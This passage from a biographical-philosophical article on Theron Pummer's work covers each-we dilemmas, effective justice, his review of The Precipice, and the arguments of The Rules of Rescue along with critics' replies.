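The entry also leaves open whether effective altruists should ask what each of them can do or what they can do together. Larry Temkin had argued that the two questions can have conflicting answers. Pummer and Matthew Clark, who was also at St Andrews, reply to this argument in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* (Clark and Pummer 2019).

In Temkin's example, Uhuru finds a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in wearing it, the battery will slightly pollute the water that a million people drink. Clark and Pummer suppose that the brain damage is a burden of 10,000 units and that the pollution burdens each drinker by one unit. Temkin thinks it is generally better to spread a larger total burden thinly over vastly more people than to impose a smaller but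 substantial burden on a few. On this view, it is better for Uhuru to dive straight in. But if 30,000 people each face the same choice and dive straight in, each of the million drinkers bears a burden of 30,000 units. That is worse overall than brain damage for 30,000 children, even though each person's choice produced the better outcome.

Clark and Pummer object that Temkin's principle conflicts with impartiality. If outcomes are to be ranked impartially, it should not matter who in particular is at which level of well-being. They compare two outcomes for the same ten people:

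| Person | Well-being in A | Well-being in B |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 |
| P2 | 2 | 4 |
| P3 | 3 | 5 |
| P4 | 4 | 6 |
| P5 | 5 | 7 |
| P6 | 6 | 8 |
| P7 | 7 | 9 |
| P8 | 8 | 10 |
| P9 | 9 | 11 |
| P10 | 10 | 2 |

At every rank from worst-off to best-off, the person in B is better off than the person in A, so B must be better from an impartial standpoint. But P10 loses eight units in B, while each of the others loses only two in A, so A is better according to Temkin's principle. Nine people are not vastly more than one, but the pattern can be extended to 1,001 people, where one person loses 999 units in B and a thousand lose two each in A.

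Their other objection is that the dilemma cannot arise if each outcome has its own fixed degree of goodness. Among the finitely many outcomes a group could produce, at least one is then no worse than any other. No member could improve on that outcome by acting differently, because the group would then have been able to produce a better one. So there is always some way for everyone to do the best they individually can without together producing a worse outcome than they could have.

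People can still fail to coordinate. Suppose you and I each choose whether to do X. The outcome is worth 10 if we both do it, 0 if neither does and −10 if only one does. If neither of us does it, neither can improve the outcome alone, but together we could. Better coordination solves this problem but could not solve Temkin's.

Temkin has long denied that outcomes have a fixed degree of goodness, so this argument will not persuade him. But it supports Clark and Pummer's more modest conclusion that the dilemma matters less to effective altruists than Temkin suggests. Cost-effectiveness estimates are already based on the assumption Temkin rejects, since they count a life saved as the same amount of good whatever the alternatives. Temkin also told Clark and Pummer that pursuing the project is likely to be permissible and laudable, though not the most laudable thing one could do.

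### Effective justice

MacAskill thinks effective altruists are unlikely to correct an injustice if they could do more good overall by leaving it in place. But many people give because they think the world is unjust. In *Effective Justice* (2020), Crisp and Pummer argue that these people also have reason to compare what their money can achieve. Crisp, a philosopher at St Anne's College, Oxford, mentored Pummer during Pummer's doctorate.

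The argument starts from the minimal view about benefiting others and replaces benefits with justice. On the resulting view, we have a reason to promote justice for everyone, more reason to promote more of it and most reason to promote as much as possible, other things being equal. If this reason sometimes outweighs all others, it could support a movement to promote justice effectively. In 2023 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell described such a movement as hypothetical.

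Many philosophers doubt that justice is something to promote. They would say that justice requires me to respect you, not to maximise the amount of respect in the world. Crisp and Pummer answer with four kinds of case:

- You must break either moderately serious promises to two people or very serious promises to ten.
- You can prevent someone else from committing either a few small injustices or many large ones.
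- You can stop a nation's institutions from denying women a legal right to free speech, or from encouraging further discrimination in promotions to top business jobs.
- You can give equal benefits to a billion of the world's worst-off people, or to a billion others, many of whom are among the better off.

In each case one option seems better in terms of justice, even if the total benefits are the same. Crisp and Pummer also argue that, while ten thousand species may be enough, preventing an injustice of a given size matters just as much however many others we have already prevented.

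They then apply this to donors. A donor with $60,000 to spend on justice in education could pay a relatively poor American student's fees at an elite university, or help Oxfam build schools for hundreds of girls in the developing world. Crisp and Pummer think justice favours giving to Oxfam. They expect that the charities that do well by this standard will often be ones effective altruists already recommend. Berkey had likewise argued in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations* (2016) that effective altruist giving is among the appropriate responses to global injustice. But justice might call for political action instead of donations.

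Critics of effective altruism would reject ranking claims of justice in this way. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) argues that giving people what they are owed is a separate moral aim from promoting their well-being, and that the two can conflict. When justice should come first, someone who acts justly has not accepted a worse result. Crary concludes that ranking charities by who does the "most good" is confused, and adds that seeing what justice requires takes a sensitivity to circumstances that detached comparisons lack.

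Crisp and Pummer avoid part of this criticism because they do not measure justice by well-being. But they treat justice as an amount to be increased, and debts are a problem for this view. If you owe Ann $1,000, you cannot settle the debt by spending the money to prevent two larger thefts from strangers. Crisp and Pummer can accept this, since they allow that the duty not to commit injustice may be stricter than the duty to prevent it. They also accept that promoting justice may require compensating people for past wrongs, including our own. A government that has wronged one community cannot instead compensate other victims who are cheaper to help. The ranking therefore applies only to what people have left after paying what they owe to particular victims. If the well-off owe a great deal for past injustices, that remainder could be a small part of their giving.

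The objection is much weaker where donors have no such debts. It is hard to believe that justice gives no more reason to protect women's freedom of speech than their chances of becoming top executives. Crisp and Pummer concede that one could consistently deny all such comparisons, as some Stoics might, but few people would.

A more practical complaint is that cost-effectiveness neglects people who are expensive to help. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) discusses the worry of Oxfam's chief executive in Britain that cost-effectiveness would favour schools in Bangladesh over schools in South Sudan, where the barriers to attendance are higher. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without help. Someone concerned with justice need not go by numbers alone, since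 helping each South Sudanese child may remove more injustice if those children are much worse off. But then we need to know how much more, and Crisp and Pummer provide no measure.

Crisp and Pummer acknowledge a deeper version of this problem. Justice in the distribution of goods and justice in institutions may be different things with no common scale, in which case each would have its own ranking. A gift to charity might improve the distribution while reinforcing an unjust economic system, and there may be no answer to whether it promotes justice overall. Amounts of justice may not add up across acts either. Harming child A by 10 units to benefit child B by 20 seems unjust, as does harming B by 10 to benefit A by 20, but together the two acts leave both children 10 units better off. They raise these difficulties without resolving them. Their argument works best for choices between similar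 injustices, such as two ways of reducing educational inequality. Pummer draws on it in chapter 5 of *The Rules of Rescue*.

### The review of *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, losing its long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. Ord thinks humanity should first make itself safe and only then work out what kind of future would be best, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Pummer praises the book in his 2020 review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, but argues that some of this philosophy cannot wait.

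One urgent question is how to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. A more sceptical approach could give odds of one in 1,000 instead of one in six. Another urgent question is whether to choose a one in a billion chance of preserving humanity's potential over saving a hundred people for certain.

Pummer also doubts that nearly all ethical views agree on the importance of reducing existential risk. Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, which Pummer later argued against. On this view, happy lives cannot make up for miserable ones, so a peaceful extinction might be better than a long future containing both. People who hold this view can still agree that a permanent dystopia would be terrible. Which risks matter most may therefore depend on ethics, and Pummer suggests that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from artificial intelligence than of other risks.

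Ord replies in the book that we should keep our options open. If we survive and later become confident that the asymmetry is correct, we can still choose a peaceful extinction. Pummer answers that we might not be able to, because humanity could become locked into a terrible future. Keeping our options open is therefore not enough to settle the matter, though this does not show that extinction would be better. Pummer allows that the full calculation may favour survival, perhaps narrowly.

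### Funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre for Effective Altruism has also funded Pummer's research. According to the University of St Andrews, it provided £23,625 for a project that ran from June 2020 to June 2021 with Pummer as principal investigator. It gave a further £14,664 for *Sure-Thing vs. Probabilistic Charitable Giving*, which ran from August 2021 to August 2022 with M. Costa-Gomes as principal investigator and Pummer as co-investigator. Both projects began after the volume with Greaves was published.

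## The Rules of Rescue and the professorship, 2021 to 2026

Oxford University Press published Pummer's first book, *The Rules of Rescue*, in January 2023, and it is free to download. The book expands the 2016 argument about charity into a general account of what people must give up to help strangers, and of when they must help more people instead of fewer. The first four chapters cover emergencies in which the strangers are nearby and the facts are simple. The last four cover how far the same rules apply to spending time and money on people far away.

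Pummer told the Blog of the APA that we must help strangers because they face serious harm, not because helping adds to the total good in the world. In his view, we may not harm, lie or steal to help. He leans towards the pluralism of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and must weigh them when they conflict. But he makes few theoretical assumptions in the book, and thinks contractualists and virtue ethicists could also accept its conclusions.

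### Requiring and permitting reasons

The first chapter explains how an act can be optional when there is a very strong reason to do it. Suppose again that you can save a stranger's life only by losing your legs. If the loss of your legs were an ordinary requiring reason against the rescue, the rescue would be wrong if that reason outweighed the stranger's life, and compulsory if the stranger's life outweighed it. Neither is plausible, because the rescue seems heroic but optional. The two reasons could be exactly balanced, but then any small extra reason to go ahead, such as also saving the stranger's hat, would make the rescue compulsory.

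Pummer avoids this by treating the loss of your legs as a permitting reason, which can justify refusing without requiring you to refuse. Roughly, an act is wrong if the requiring reasons favour some alternative and no permitting reason is strong enough to justify passing up that alternative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that saving a stranger's life is a requiring reason of strength 10, losing your legs is a permitting reason of strength 30, and muddying your clothes is a permitting reason of strength 1. You must then wade into the pond if it would only muddy your clothes, since 10 is more than 1, but you need not lose your legs to save one stranger. If losing your legs would save five strangers, the requiring reasons add up to 50 and you must sacrifice your legs. Someone who thinks that even this sacrifice is optional can accept the same structure and give the legs a higher number.

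Permitting reasons come from losses of well-being and from autonomy, roughly a person's freedom to decide how to live. Pummer told the Blog of the APA that someone who could give away half of their resources without losing any well-being or autonomy would have no significant permission to keep them.

### Saving one or saving two

Suppose one stranger is drowning on your left and two on your right, and you can save either the one or the two without sacrificing anything. Pummer argues in the second chapter that it is wrong to save the one. The American philosopher John Taurek had rejected this view in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), arguing that nobody suffers the combined loss of two deaths, since each person loses only their own life. Taurek would have flipped a coin to decide which side to save, even with five people on one side.

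The best-known reply comes from Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon. If there were one stranger on each side, the reasons to save them would balance. If a second person is then added to one side, that person's life should count for something, but it seems to make no difference if you may still choose either side. Taurek's defenders can answer that a coin flip takes the second person into account by giving them the same even chance of survival as everyone else. This answer is coherent, but it would also apply to a choice between one person and a million, where few people would flip a coin.

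Pummer reaches the same verdict as Kamm and Scanlon without relying on a sum of suffering that nobody experiences. You have a requiring reason to save each person, so you have more reason to go right, where there are more people, than left. You have no permitting reason to go left, though you would if the person there were your child.

### Wrong but praiseworthy

The article on charity implied that in Arm Donor, someone who gives up an arm to save only one stranger acts wrongly, while a bystander does not. Pummer addressed this uncomfortable verdict in "Impermissible Yet Praiseworthy", published in *Ethics* in 2021, and again in the book. Philosophers commonly assume that a wrong act deserves blame unless the agent has an excuse, such as panic or ignorance. Pummer argues that the rescuer can deserve praise on balance even without an excuse, and more praise than a bystander who permissibly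 saves nobody.

Whether an act is wrong depends on the alternatives, while how much praise the agent deserves depends on how well they responded to the reasons they had. The rescuer made a great sacrifice, giving up an arm in response to one stranger's need, but failed to respond to the others' need. That failure counts against the rescuer but need not cancel the credit for the sacrifice. The bystander did nothing wrong or admirable.

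Whether the rescuer deserves praise depends largely on why they left the others to die. Someone who has decided to lose an arm, and knows that doing so could save two people, needs some motive for saving only one. If the motive is contempt for the other person, it is hard to see why the rescuer should deserve praise overall. Donors usually have more ordinary motives. They like a certain charity, or they have never compared it with others. Pummer's claim is therefore easier to accept about giving than about the rescues he uses to introduce it. Someone who accepts it can also think that a donor should have chosen a better charity and still admire the gift.

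### From ponds to charities

Unlike someone drowning in a nearby pond, the people a donor to a malaria charity could help are far away and out of sight. Many others could help them instead, and their problems are partly the result of social injustice. Pummer argues that none of these differences makes it permissible to refuse help that would be required at the pond.

One can test such claims by changing the pond case one feature at a time. Suppose the pond is on another continent and you can release a lifebelt there with your phone. Doing nothing still seems wrong, despite the distance. It also doesn't seem to matter if you know about the child only from a reliable alarm, or if ten other people have received the same alarm and are ignoring it. If someone pushed the child in, that person has wronged the child and has a special duty to help, but you must still help if they won't.

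Shelly Kagan pointed out a well-known limit of this kind of test in the 1980s. A feature that makes no difference in one setting may make a difference in combination with others. But a critic who uses this point against Pummer would have to say which combination matters and why. The fact that someone is far away, out of sight and also someone else's responsibility does not seem to be a better excuse than any of these features alone.

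Igneski (2024), a philosopher at McMaster University, discusses one consequence of the argument in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In a case called Pond, you can rescue one drowning person at a cost of $6,000. In Charity, each $3,000 you donate saves a life. If you have only $6,000 and face both cases at once, Pummer's rules imply that, other things being equal, you must donate the money and let the person in front of you drown. Igneski disagrees and expects many other readers to disagree.

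The book makes a possible exception for what it calls risky diffusion, where the chance of saving the greater number is very small. For example, $6,000 might buy a one in a million chance of saving two million people. The expected number of lives saved is still two, but you may, and perhaps must, rescue the drowning person. Igneski points out that this exception does not help with the original case, in which the donation definitely saves two people.

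Pummer could say that the original case is unlike anything donors face, and that our reluctance to walk past the pond comes from habits that serve us well elsewhere. That would be reasonable. But if we may set aside a strong intuition about Pond and Charity because we cannot find a principle behind it, critics may also set aside the intuition that it is wrong to give up an arm to save one stranger instead of a hundred.

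Igneski also complains that this part of the book says too little about politics. Larry Temkin, drawing on the economist Angus Deaton, argued in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) that aid can do more harm than good, for instance by weakening the incentive to build accountable local institutions. The political philosopher Monique Deveaux objects that a focus on the duties of the well-off leaves poor people out of the response to their own poverty.

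Temkin's objection concerns the effects of aid. If it is correct about a given charity, Pummer's rules do not favour giving to that charity, since the reason to give was that giving prevents serious harm. Under the rules, donors should then support something that works better, which might be political. Deveaux's objection is more fundamental, because an outside donor could prevent a great deal of harm and still leave the people affected with no more power than before. Pummer can count that as a loss by drawing on his work with Crisp on promoting justice, which the fifth chapter uses, but that work does not establish how much harm it would be worth accepting to avoid the loss.

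### Amplification

If distant strangers have nearly the same claim on our help as strangers drowning nearby, there is almost always someone we could be helping, and we may be required to spend most of our lives doing so. Pummer responds to this problem in the sixth chapter. Suppose that every hour you can save a different stranger by giving up an hour of your time. Wanting that hour to yourself is surely not enough to justify letting someone die. This is true every hour, so it seems that you must spend your whole life on rescues, which is hard to believe.

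Pummer argues that your reason to help stays just as strong as you save more people, because the thousandth stranger has as much at stake as the first. But your permission to stop, he argues, grows stronger with the sacrifices you make for others over your life, until eventually you may keep an hour for yourself even though someone will die.

Suppose the reason to save a life has strength 100 and the permission to keep an hour starts at 1. If the permission grows by 1 for every 300 hours you give up, it reaches 100 after 29,700 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. From then on you may sometimes take an hour off. You still have to help if an hour would save five people, since the reasons then add up to 500, or if saving someone would take only a few seconds. Pummer does not offer such a formula, and he thinks it may be vague when a person has done enough.

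For Pummer, future sacrifices count as well as past ones. The relevant amount is how much you reasonably expect to have given up for others by the end of your life, so you may help a lot when you are young and then stop, leave most of it until later, or spread it out. Philosophers have traditionally called helping others an imperfect duty, meaning that people have some choice about when and how to fulfil it. Pummer can explain this choice while maintaining that there is a reason to help on every occasion.

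Counting future sacrifices seems to invite procrastination. A person of thirty could plan to give generously at sixty, and at sixty could plan to do so at seventy. Requiring the expectation to be reasonable partly addresses this, because a long record of broken plans makes the next plan harder to believe. But it does not address the case of someone who sincerely and reasonably plans to give later and then dies at fifty. Here Pummer partly falls back on the claim that such a person at least acted as a morally conscientious person would, though they may still have done less than they should.

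Igneski likes the book's comparison of permitting reasons to a breakwater built up against a tide of requiring reasons, but says it is little use until we know how high the breakwater has to be, that is, how strong permissions are. To work that out, we would need a deeper account of what autonomy-based permissions rest on. Igneski also asks why we should expect the two kinds of reason to balance at a moderate level of sacrifice instead of a very high or very low one.

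This seems to be the most serious criticism of the book. In the example above, if the permission grew by 1 for every 3,000 hours instead of every 300, a person would need to work full-time for almost 150 years before taking an hour off. Amplification doesn't rule out that rate, so Pummer has to rely on the judgment that such a life would be too much to ask, which is the judgment the argument started from. The hourly case shows that a moderate view needs something like amplification if every stranger's life is to count equally, but it doesn't show how moderate the view should be.

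### Ten percent to one charity or fifty to another

In the last chapter, Pummer suggests that a significant proportion of people must spend at least 10 percent of their lifetime resources on helping others, the same share as the Giving What We Can pledge. He told the Blog of the APA that he chose the figure partly because it is simple and people already know about tithing. People are really required to give up some well-being and autonomy, but income is easier to measure. He suspects that many typical people in affluent countries would lose only a little of either by giving away a tenth of what they have. Someone with a low income, expensive medical needs or relatives to support might be required to give less, and someone very rich could presumably give much more with the same personal sacrifice.

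This does not mean that everyone must give to the most cost-effective charities. Suppose that $20,000 would save five lives through a malaria charity or one life through a cancer charity, and that you have a strong personal connection to the cancer charity, perhaps because a parent died of the disease. If your lifetime resources are $2 million, giving 10 percent of them, or $200,000, to the malaria charity would save fifty people. Saving the same number through the cancer charity would take $1 million, or 50 percent. Pummer argues that you may give the 50 percent to the cancer charity instead.

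You would not then be an effective altruist, because your $1 million would save 50 people when it could have saved 250. But you would have helped as much as an effective altruist who gave 10 percent. *The Rules of Rescue* concludes, more generally, that many of us must help at least as much over our lives as we would have as effective altruists. A personal connection can justify helping less efficiently, but it doesn't reduce how much we must help. It also doesn't justify choosing a much less effective cancer charity over another that we care about equally.

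This permission is narrower than it first appears. If the malaria charity were ten times as cost-effective as your favourite charity, you would have to give your favourite everything you have to do as much good as a 10 percent gift to the malaria charity. If it were twenty times as cost-effective, you could not match that gift at all. Pummer's earlier work stressed that differences of a hundredfold or more are common. A donor whose favourite cause is that much less cost-effective could give it part of their money, but would have to do most of their helping elsewhere.

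It is also unclear why the amount of help should be the standard. Amplification depends on how much people sacrifice. A donor who gives 30 percent to the cancer charity saves thirty people and gives up three times as much money as the donor who saves fifty from malaria. If sacrifice strengthens the permission to stop, the first donor seems to have the better claim to have done enough. Pummer could reply that giving to a cause close to one's heart is less of a sacrifice, or that sacrifices count for less when they could easily have achieved more. The first reply will be true of only some donors, and the second needs its own argument.

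### Reliance on intuitions

Igneski recommends the book and calls its combination of moderate morality and effective altruism attractive, but has doubts about its method. Pummer starts nearly every step from an intuition about an invented case and then looks for a principle that explains it. Readers who don't share the intuition have little reason to accept the explanation. Pummer answers at the book's main turning points that people who disagree can substitute their own explanation. Igneski finds this not entirely satisfying, and is more concerned about readers who do share the intuitions and want to know what ultimately justifies them.

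Pummer's decision to assume as little theory as possible helps to explain the gap. A contractualist and a follower of Ross would justify the permission to keep one's legs in different ways, and a book written for both cannot rely on either justification. This approach is sensible for most of the book's conclusions. For example, the claim that one may not save fewer people for the same sacrifice needs only the view that every life counts and that nothing favours the smaller group. But the 10 percent figure depends on exactly how strong the permissions are, which a theory of their basis might have settled.

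### Professor at St Andrews

Pummer was a senior lecturer when the book came out and had become a professor by November 2025. On 11 November CEPPA (2025) announced that Pummer would give an inaugural professorial lecture the next day, as part of the department's showcase of such lectures. The lecture had the same title as the book. Pummer also published an article that year, "Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy".
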